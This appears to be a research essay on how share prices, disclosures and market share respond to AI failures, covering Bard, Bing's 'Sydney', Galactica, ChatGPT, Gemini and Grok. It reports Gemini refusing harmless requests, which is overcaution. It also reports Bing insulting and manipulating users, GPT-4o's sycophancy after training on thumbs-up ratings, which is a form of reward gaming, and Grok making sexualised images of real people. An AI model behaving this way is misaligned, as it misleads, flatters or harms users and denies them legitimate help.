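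Research on cyber incidents shows that even a large event study can mislead. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used news reports from 2012–22 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. The losses totaled $277 billion in market value over the period. The average was significant well beyond the 1% level under the usual calculation, but was no longer statistically significant after two corrections.

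The first correction accounts for share prices swinging more widely around an incident than in the quiet period before it. Estimating the noise from the quiet period therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. The second accounts for similar companies' shares moving together, which means 100 incidents provide less information than 100 independent observations.

Even a weak correlation between abnormal returns can greatly increase the standard error of their average. Suppose a study covers 120 incidents and each abnormal return has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the returns are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.37 points, and an average fall of 0.89% is about 2.4 times as large. If the average correlation between returns is only 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.96 points, which is larger than the fall.

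This error is likely in studies of AI failures. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that could be matched to company filings, and shares in large technology companies often rise and fall together. An average over 120 AI failures is therefore strong evidence only if it holds after both corrections.

After the corrections, the best estimate is still a fall of 0.89%, though it is much more uncertain, so they do not prove that cyber incidents are harmless. Some kinds of incident stood out. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. But Maréchal and colleagues found these effects after testing many possible explanations, and a search like that will turn up some effects by chance.

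Many AI failures may be too minor to affect a share price. Of the publicly reported chatbot failures in *RealHarm*, 69% led to no change in how the company ran the product, 19% led to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown. Financial loss was the main harm to the company in only two cases. In one of them, an error by Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value.

### Which harms reach the firm's accounts

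Shareholders have a financial reason to punish a company for a harm only if they expect it to cost the company money. US securities law similarly requires companies to warn only of "material" risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. This may explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered most system failures but hardly any harms to society at large.

For half of the incidents, the company didn't mention that type of risk in either the filing in force beforehand or the next one. Differences in how many risks companies warn about don't fully explain the gap between failures and social harms. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, which should remove any real connection between the warnings and the harms. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of the social harms, compared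 with 29% after the shuffling.

Filings seem more likely to cover a risk when someone can make the company pay for the harm. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, and filings covered a little under half of those incidents. Disinformation harms the public in general, which rarely gives any one person a claim. Fraud is a middle case. When criminals use fake videos of celebrities in scam adverts on Facebook, the victims lose money, but US law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. Filings omitted this type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents. Even when companies warn of system failures, they often describe only the harm to themselves. Of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety or technical failures, the relevant passages for 245 named only the company as a victim.

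Companies omitted 61% of system failures from their filings in 2016–19 but only 19% in 2024–26. The share omitted fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards for discriminatory or toxic output that demeaned whole groups of people. These declines followed ChatGPT's release and coincided with new European rules, and Allmendinger and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. The share hardly changed for social harms, and companies have still omitted 96% of them since 2024. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even failures that hurt the companies themselves, perhaps because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such large businesses.

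This suggests that investors will reward a company more for spending extra months before launch on reliability than on reducing harm to the public. Large fines could change that. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for prohibited practices. But a technology company may be worth many times its annual revenue. For a company worth eight times its revenue, a 10% fine would equal 1.25% of its value, far less than Jovanovic's recall tax of 55–60%.

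In an analysis cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland, Zhao Wang and Fan Zhang (2026) found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Honest warnings may reduce the loss. Or investors may have marked the share down before the incident, so that the total loss was just as large but part of it came earlier. Companies that disclose more may also be larger or better prepared. An event study around the incident cannot distinguish between these explanations.

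### Do investors demand a premium for AI risk?

An incident can lower a company's share price once. A lasting risk could also make investors demand a higher return, or premium, for holding the share, making it more expensive for the company to raise money. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested for this premium using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016–25. Shen sorted the articles by type of risk and built a daily measure of coverage for each of four types: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each share responded to unexpected changes in coverage. If investors demand a premium for a risk, the shares most exposed to it should earn more on average.

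Only misinformation passed this test reliably. The shares most exposed to coverage of misinformation earned about 0.5% a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for standard measures of risk. But the peaks in this coverage came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen thinks investors want compensation for uncertainty about future rules. The premium is therefore weak evidence that investors penalise companies whose products mislead people.

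Shen could not test system failures in the same way because the articles provided no separate measure of them. News about AI may also affect technology shares as a group. Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks*, found that three AI-related indexes predicted the risk of a crash in these shares. They attribute this to investors' attention and fear of missing out, which is separate from the cost of any one company's mistakes.

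Standard financial theory suggests that most product failures should not carry a risk premium. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one company's chatbot misbehaves, and may own the competitor that gains its customers. A reckless developer's share price should still fall if investors expect lawsuits or lost sales to reduce its profits. But investors have no reason to demand a higher return just because its failures are hard to predict, unless those failures are likely to hit many companies at once.

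## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google presented rival search chatbots a day apart, and both made mistakes in public. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day, and that loss became the standard example of what an AI error can cost.

### Three days in February

Google announced LaMDA, the language model behind its chatbot, in 2021 but kept it from the public. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) quotes Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, as saying that the company did not want to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". Google therefore waited at least partly for safety reasons, though it also had a very profitable search business that a chatbot might disrupt.

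OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put pressure on Google to respond. On Monday 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive announced a chatbot called Bard in a blog post, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). Selected testers would try it first, and the public would get it within weeks. The post included a short animation in which someone asked Bard which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about.

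On Tuesday Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did (Microsoft, 2023). The release was also limited, with a waiting list, but Microsoft planned to let in millions of people within weeks. Bass (2023) reported that the company hoped to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% that day.

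On Wednesday Reuters reported that one of Bard's answers in the animation was wrong. Bard had credited the Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004. The report came out just before Google's presentation about its AI plans. Alphabet's shares closed down 7.7%.

### A penalty for error or for being late?

*Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, Reuters) gave two causes for the $100 billion loss in Alphabet's market value, though people usually mention only the wrong answer. The other was Google's presentation, which had disappointed investors, who worried that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. The presentation gave no details of how or when Google would add Bard to its search engine, whereas some people could already use Microsoft's product.

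The two causes affect the break-even rule in opposite ways. A penalty for error is part of *L*, the loss from a public failure, and is a reason to wait, while a penalty for being late is part of *V*, the value of the lead, and is a reason to ship.

We cannot tell how much each piece of news contributed to the fall in the share price, because both arrived on the same morning. Microsoft's rise of about 3% during Wednesday's trading doesn't help either, because investors would have expected Microsoft to win customers whether they thought Bard was unreliable or merely late. Some may also have taken the error as a sign that Google was behind. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Coulter and Bensinger, thought that Google had been slow to put its research into its search product and then rushed the announcement to catch up. If so, being late helped cause the error.

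The error alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. Bard was not yet open to the public, so Google had no customers to compensate or product to recall. Time notes that Alphabet's shares had fallen only 2.8% after its latest profits missed forecasts.

By a rough calculation, a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value means investors would have had to expect Google to permanently lose about 11 percentage points of the search market. Search Engine Land's *One year later* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that each point is worth $2 billion in revenue a year, and Alphabet's market value at the time of the fall was about 4.5 times its annual revenue. It seems unlikely that so many people would leave Google over a mistake about a telescope, but they might leave for a better way of searching.

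Microsoft's demonstration contained worse errors. The AI researcher Dmitri Brereton found that Bing had misreported the accounts of the clothing company Gap, as Gordon describes. Bing gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% instead of 3.9%, and a forecast of rising sales when Gap had forecast a decline. Microsoft's shares had no comparable one-day fall. The comparison is imperfect because these errors came to light days after the event and Microsoft had much less search revenue to lose. Still, it suggests that investors cared more about which company was ahead than about the chatbots' accuracy.

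Alphabet's shares fell again on Thursday, bringing the two-day loss to about $170 billion, according to Bloomberg. The Irish Times (2023) put the total fall at 18%. In May, Google demonstrated a more conversational search engine and opened Bard to more people. The shares then rose 12% in about a week, adding $160 billion in value (Wittenstein, *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*, 2023). They gained another 5.3% on a single day in December after Google released its Gemini model. That brought their gain for 2023 to 55%, which matched Microsoft's and exceeded the Nasdaq 100 index's 46% (Bloomberg, *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position*, 2023).

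Alphabet's shares recovered on news that Google was catching up, without any evidence that Bard had become more reliable. This fits the view that investors worried more about Google falling behind than about Bard's mistake. But many other things affected the share price over those ten months, and it might have risen more without the mistake.

### "Sydney"

Bing's chatbot soon misbehaved too. It insulted Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien's appearance and compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a report by the US radio network NPR, describes both conversations.

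Microsoft may have been warned about the Bing chatbot's behaviour. It had begun testing an earlier chat feature, code-named "Sydney", in India in 2020. In November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the messages were genuine, but they closely resembled what reporters saw later. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but if the complaint was real, a user had reported it to Microsoft before the launch.

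Scott's argument has some merit, though. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. A few testers had chatted for two hours, and Microsoft had not expected people to use a search engine this way. Of the ratings for Bing's AI answers, 71% were positive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tried to anticipate every interaction might take so long that competitors would overtake it, but he still considered Microsoft's release irresponsible.

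On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, so the daily limit affected few people. But many testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six per session and 60 per day. By 25 March they were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

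This partial recall was much milder than Microsoft's response in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay soon after launch for posting racist messages. Bing's users kept the product and lost only the ability to hold long conversations, which Microsoft mostly restored within five weeks.

Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of Bing, told NPR that the company did not regret the release. Two weeks after the launch, Bicheno (2023) argued in *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing* that the scandal had even helped the company. Publicity could have persuaded people to try Bing, but it would have been worth little to Microsoft unless they kept using it.

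### How much of the search market Bing won

Few of the people who tried the new Bing stayed at first. Bing's worldwide share rose from 2.81% in February 2023 to 3.43% in January 2024, and its United States share rose from 6.35% to 7.87%. Search Engine Land took these figures from StatCounter, a firm that counts the visits search engines send to websites. Microsoft estimated that each percentage point was worth $2 billion a year, so the worldwide gain of 0.62 points was worth about $1.2 billion a year, well under 1% of the company's revenue.

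The yearly averages that MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) calculated from StatCounter's data put that gain in perspective.

| Bing's average share | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.46% | 8.03% |
| 2014 | 3.64% | 9.90% |
| 2022 | 3.20% | 6.91% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 6.64% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 7.38% |
| 2025 | 4.03% | 7.98% |
| 2026 (January–September) | 4.85% | 9.53% |

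Bing's average share was lower in the year of the launch than in the year before. It has grown by about half since 2022, but its US share is still slightly below its 2014 level. Most of the growth came after January 2024. Google began showing AI answers to ordinary US users that May, so for much of this period Bing no longer offered something Google lacked. Being first may have contributed to the later gains, but the timing gives little reason to think it was the main cause.

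Microsoft's own figures are more favorable. It told Quartz about a year after the launch that Bing had 100 million daily users, and it reported a billion monthly users in early 2026. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Market Share Grows As Google's Slightly Declines*, Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, credited AI with the gains in share. He said Bing has also grown more recently by supplying search results to other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Meta AI.

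StatCounter may miss some use of Bing, because it counts nothing when Bing's chatbot answers a question so well that the user visits no website. But Google's AI answers reduce clicks in the same way, and Microsoft's user numbers could rise without any gain in share if people searched more overall. Google reported in the third quarter of 2026 that its searches were growing at the fastest rate in five years.

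### Defaults and habit

Bing has a much larger market share on desktop computers than on phones. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) puts its worldwide share on phones at 0.6% in October 2026. Its desktop share was about 9% in August and 15% in October, but StatCounter's desktop series jumped in September, so the increase may not be real.

Defaults probably explain much of the gap. Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing unless the user changes the setting, while most phones come set to Google. The Bing chatbot was also available on phones, so if it had drawn many people to Bing, Bing should have gained there too. Edge has also gained browser share for 20 consecutive quarters, which would have brought Bing more searches even without a chatbot.

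Google acts as if defaults matter. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case. Statista's *Online Search* attributes Google's dominance largely to the quality of its results but says that default settings helped consolidate it.

People's habit of using Google is harder to measure. When Bing arrived in 2009, Google had been running for a decade and people already used its name to mean searching the web. On the day of the 2023 launch, Morgan Stanley analysts warned that changing people's search habits could be difficult and expensive.

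People can still change those habits for a new kind of product. ChatGPT wasn't the default on any device when it launched, yet an OpenAI executive said in late 2026 that it handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). That is OpenAI's own count and depends on what the company considers search-like. Even so, it suggests that Bing's chatbot struggled partly because it was attached to a search engine most people had already decided not to use.

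### Google's mistakes in 2024

Google announced AI answers for its search engine in May 2023, three months after Bing's chatbot launched (Fortune, 2023), but kept them as an optional experiment for another year. Between February 2023 and January 2024, Google's share of worldwide search fell by 1.9 percentage points, and Bing gained only about a third of that.

Google's next public failure involved image generation. In February 2024 it renamed Bard as Gemini, shortly after giving it the ability to generate images of people. Users soon found that requests for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers could produce people of implausibly varied ethnicity. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after the feature appeared. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then oversaw search, attributed the errors to Google's tuning the system to show a range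 of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Alphabet's shares held steady on the day of the pause and the day after, then fell more than 4% the following Monday. The delay makes the cause uncertain. Investors may have been reacting to a weekend of criticism or to renewed doubts about whether Google could compete in AI. Google hoped to restore the feature within weeks but took six months, and then offered it first to paying customers. Gemini was still usable without it, and its app has since reached a billion users.

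Google handled the errors in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, very differently. It released the feature to all US users on 14 May 2024. Within days people were sharing answers that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which came from an old joke on Reddit, and eating a small rock every day, which came from a satirical article. On 30 May Google's head of search, Liz Reid, announced more than a dozen changes, including using less satire and fewer forum posts as sources and showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions. Google removed some individual answers but never withdrew the feature.

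Alphabet's shares had fallen sharply after the Bard and Gemini incidents but did not this time, even though advice to eat rocks is more dangerous than an inaccurate picture of a soldier. Investors may have thought the errors were easy to fix, or been relieved that Google was finally using AI in its main product. Google went on to show the summaries more often. According to figures collected by Searchlab, they appeared for 6% of the search terms in one sample in January 2025, peaked at 25% in July and fell to 16% in November.

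Google could withstand these mistakes partly because people already used its search engine. Someone who sees a foolish summary can scroll down to the ordinary results, whereas a new company's first users may leave. This advantage also limited the harm from waiting, and Google lost few users to Bing despite giving Microsoft more than a year's head start with AI answers in search. Google's experience is therefore weak evidence of how waiting would affect a start-up with no existing customers.

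In February 2023, investors had feared a much larger loss. If Alphabet's managers took the $100 billion fall in market value as a guide, they had a strong reason to hurry, but Bing's later share suggests they had more time than investors thought.

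## ChatGPT's early lead and how much of it lasted

ChatGPT was an early leader among chatbots but not the first. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how people in 2020 were already befriending chatbots on Replika, a companion app that used one of OpenAI's earlier language models. Meta opened a public demo of its language model Galactica two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

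### Why Galactica failed and ChatGPT didn't

Meta presented Galactica in November 2022 as a model for science that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The paper *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times as large. But the demo soon gave users plausible nonsense and some offensive text, and Meta took it down after three days.

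ChatGPT launched on 30 November and, like Galactica, made things up, yet it reached a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users within two months. False answers alone therefore cannot explain why Galactica failed.

ChatGPT and Galactica differed partly in what people expected of them. OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT as a free research preview, and the first limitation it listed was that the chatbot sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers. Meta had also warned users, with four disclaimers on the Galactica demo. But invented facts ruin a scientific summary, whereas someone who wanted a poem or help with an email could still get something useful from ChatGPT. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that people had treated a research project as a finished product. Pineau also said that Galactica invented facts less often than other models.

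OpenAI had also prepared its model better. Its staff had people rank alternative answers, trained the model to produce the kind those people preferred, and added a filter for unsafe content. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, said that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks", meaning one without this further training (quoted in Willison, 2023). VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes how its reporter, who had been disappointed to learn that Galactica produced antisemitic content, asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was relieved to find safeguards.

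Releasing Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT gave Meta no visible advantage, and Galactica's failure made the company more cautious. When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access, but someone leaked the model within a week. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the hostile reaction to Galactica for the restriction.

The two launches differed in too many ways to show whether launching sooner helps. But the later product won, and it had been through more safety work.

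### ChatGPT's share of the market

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. It had 500 million in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 800 million that November, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

ChatGPT's market share fell over the same period, but the size of the fall depends on the measure. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, uses estimates of visits to seven chatbots' websites. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, count daily users of seven mobile apps worldwide. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reports another firm's app data, which cover the United States, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It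 Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

| What is counted | ChatGPT's earlier share | ChatGPT's later share |
|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide (Momentic) | 76.5% in February 2025 | 56.6% in October 2026 |
| Daily app users worldwide (Cohen and colleagues) | 89% in May 2023 or later | 79% in December 2025 |
| US app market (Nolan) | 69.1% in January 2025 | 45.3% in January 2026 |
| Daily app users in the US (The Algorithmic Bridge) | 57% in August 2025 | 42% in February 2026 |

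The app figures for December 2025 and January 2026 differ by more than 30 points. One covers the world and the other the United States, and the two firms may also include different apps. Some published figures may not measure use. StatCounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80% to 52% in a single month in autumn 2026, while ChatGPT's share of web visits changed by less than a point. Momentic suspects that StatCounter counts how often people follow links from a chatbot to other websites.

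The web figures are the longest consistent recent series. ChatGPT still had 78–79% of visits in August 2025, almost three years after its launch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) reports that its share had dropped to 61.7% by February 2026. It fell to a low of 53.7% in May, then recovered slightly.

Rivals matched OpenAI's models within months but took years to win over many of its users, probably because most people do not compare models every few months. The typical pioneer in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories led for five years. ChatGPT has led for four and still gets more web visits than the other six chatbots combined.

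### Gemini's late rise

Google's Gemini gained the most from ChatGPT's decline. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT lost 23 points of web share between June 2025 and May 2026. Gemini gained about 19 points and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about 7, and some of that share came from smaller rivals. Gemini's share peaked at 28.6% in June 2026 and had fallen to 24.7% by October.

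Google could promote Gemini through its search engine, the Android phone system and its office software. But it had all three long before ChatGPT, and Gemini still had only 5.6% of web visits in February 2025. New features probably mattered too. In August 2025 Google released an image generator called Nano Banana, and downloads of the Gemini app rose 373%. Microsoft also had excellent distribution through Windows, yet its Copilot chatbot gets 0.7% of web visits. Most people who use Copilot, however, do so inside other Microsoft products.

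Gemini's users opened the app less regularly than ChatGPT's. In December 2025, about 17% of the Gemini app's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT. Google earned about 60 cents a year directly from each daily user of the app, while OpenAI earned about $9. Google can accept the lower revenue because the chatbot keeps people from taking their searches elsewhere.

Gemini's rise was also weaker among US app users. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports that Gemini's monthly US app users grew 31% in a year, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and 349% for Claude.

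Google's experience suggests that a wealthy follower can win a large audience more than two years after entering the market. A start-up without Android or a search engine could not count on the same result.

### Losing share while growing

ChatGPT's share of the market fell, but it gained users because the market grew. Cohen and colleagues report that its daily app users rose from 122 million to 392 million while its share fell from 89% to about 79%. Had it kept 89% of the same market, it would have ended with about 440 million daily users, roughly 50 million more than it did.

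On the web, overall growth has not made up for ChatGPT's lost share. Total visits to the seven chatbots rose 27% in the year to October 2026, but visits to ChatGPT fell 2%. Gemini added about 1.5 billion monthly visits and Claude about 1 billion. ChatGPT's reported growth in weekly users over roughly the same period probably came largely through its apps, which web figures don't include. People may also be visiting the website less often.

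Many people use several chatbots, so ChatGPT's share of visits can fall without the same proportion of its users leaving. Nolan cites an estimate that one in five AI app users has more than one app, a much lower proportion than in Awan and colleagues' survey. Its respondents rated Claude best for technical tasks, ChatGPT for learning and communication, and Gemini for creating content, which gives people a reason to keep more than one.

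OpenAI's large audience has not yet made it profitable. Its mobile apps brought in more than $9 million a day in December 2025, but over 90% of users paid nothing, and the company reportedly expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026. It has since begun to earn money from free users through advertising. The share of US ChatGPT conversations with an advert rose from 14% in May 2026 to 26% in June, according to The Next Web. Investors have still paid for the growth, valuing OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion by that November.

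### Do launches enlarge the whole market?

Cohen and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after 15 major launches between May 2023 and December 2025. Total daily users rose each time, by 13.7% on average, and revenue rose by an average of 12%. Total downloads grew in only about half of the cases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's user base also grew. Cohen and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that one firm can gain users only if another loses them.

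They also warn that they cannot show the launches caused the growth. Some launches came so close together that the study may count the same growth twice, and press coverage or the season may have brought in users. The data leave out business contracts and software that connects directly to the models. Business customers may choose differently. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among them.

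A larger problem is that the study doesn't compare launches with ordinary months, even though the market roughly tripled over its 31 months. A 13.7% rise would stand out if that growth were even, at less than 4% a month, but much of it seems to have come late. The starting figure of 122 million daily users can't date from May 2023, because ChatGPT had only about 100 million *weekly* users six months later. ChatGPT also gained more than 100 million daily users in the first quarter of 2025 alone. If the market tripled in a year, it was growing almost 10% a month anyway, and the launches added little. A rival's launch could also have slowed ChatGPT's growth without reversing it, and the study would not have detected that loss.

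The web market for chatbots was almost flat from March to September 2026, which makes it easier to see whether rivals take visits from one another. Between May and October, ChatGPT and Claude together gained 784 million monthly visits, while the other five chatbots lost 467 million, equal to about 60% of that gain. Competition therefore looks closer to zero-sum when the market stops growing, although visit counts don't show whether the same people switched.

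A lead is usually worth less in a market that isn't zero-sum, because a firm that waits can still win customers who haven't chosen a product yet. In the hypothetical case used for the break-even rule, the firm gave up a lead worth $2 billion by waiting and cut the chance of a public failure by 20 percentage points. If it could later recover half of that value by winning new customers, the lead would be worth $1 billion. The break-even loss would then fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so safety delays would pay in more cases.

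But rapid growth can also make a lead more valuable, because many people are choosing their first assistant. Awan and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT's first-time users stayed loyal to it. So a firm that waits loses little only if new users remain willing to switch.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update is a useful test of whether a visible fault drives users away, because the company admitted the fault and withdrew the update within days. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that do well on several measures, such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery.

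In the trial before launch, users who got the flattering version were more likely to return daily, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the fault looked like an improvement. OpenAI launched that version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to please. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI still did not have one.

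The recall was only partial, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI has not said how the update or its withdrawal affected usage. ChatGPT's share of web visits rose from 76.5% in February 2025 to 79.0% in May, and its weekly users grew by 300 million over the following months, so there is no sign of a lasting loss. But monthly figures could easily miss a brief dip, and withdrawing the update quickly may have prevented a larger one.

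Some users suffered more serious harm than these figures indicate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

After the recall, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when trial results looked good. In August it released GPT-5, a new default model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Two months later Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now faced competitive pressure against a safety improvement it had already made.

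### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, paying customers complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored access to it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

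*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. The largest group (30%) concerned people's experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI.

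Both studies covered only people who took part in the debate, so they don't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions. But the campaign suggests that market pressure is an unreliable way to reduce sycophancy, since OpenAI faced complaints when its chatbot flattered people too much and again when it flattered them less.

### Did users leave over the Pentagon deal?

The best data on switching come from a political controversy rather than a product fault. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) after Anthropic refused one. Critics urged people to quit ChatGPT.

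*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Two days later, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week. Some of the two-day fall may have been due to the weekend. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and even a fourfold rise can involve few people if uninstalls are normally rare. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so a shift that greatly changed Claude's numbers could have little effect on ChatGPT's.

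In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the *Three Strategic Bets* study, said that OpenAI's active users were basically flat in the immediate aftermath while Anthropic's rose sharply. He attributes this to publicity that drew new people to AI assistants. Some people may also have started using Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

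Claude's web visits more than doubled, from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, and stayed above that level. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by about seven points between February and April, but it had been falling since the previous autumn, so the boycott cannot account for all of the decline.

Subscriptions are a stricter test, because people who keep a free app may rarely open it. YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. These figures don't isolate the effect of the boycott, because these customers had already tried a rival and the six months also included new models and price changes. Of subscribers who paid only for ChatGPT in December, 80.4% were still paying for it six months later.

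## Grok and Character.AI: growth, scandal and lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update so quickly that any effect on usage is hard to see. Grok and Character.AI kept similar faults for much longer. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, produced sexualised images of real people when users asked for them. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, offered companions that young people found absorbing, and several families later blamed the app for their children's deaths.

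### Grok grew through two scandals

Musk's company xAI entered the chatbot market in 2023, after ChatGPT, and advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots refused. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted the posts, apologised and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions.

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's tools for making and editing images to all users. By January people were using them to undress real people in photographs, mostly women, and posting the results on X. Some of the images showed children, at least 23,000 by an estimate cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

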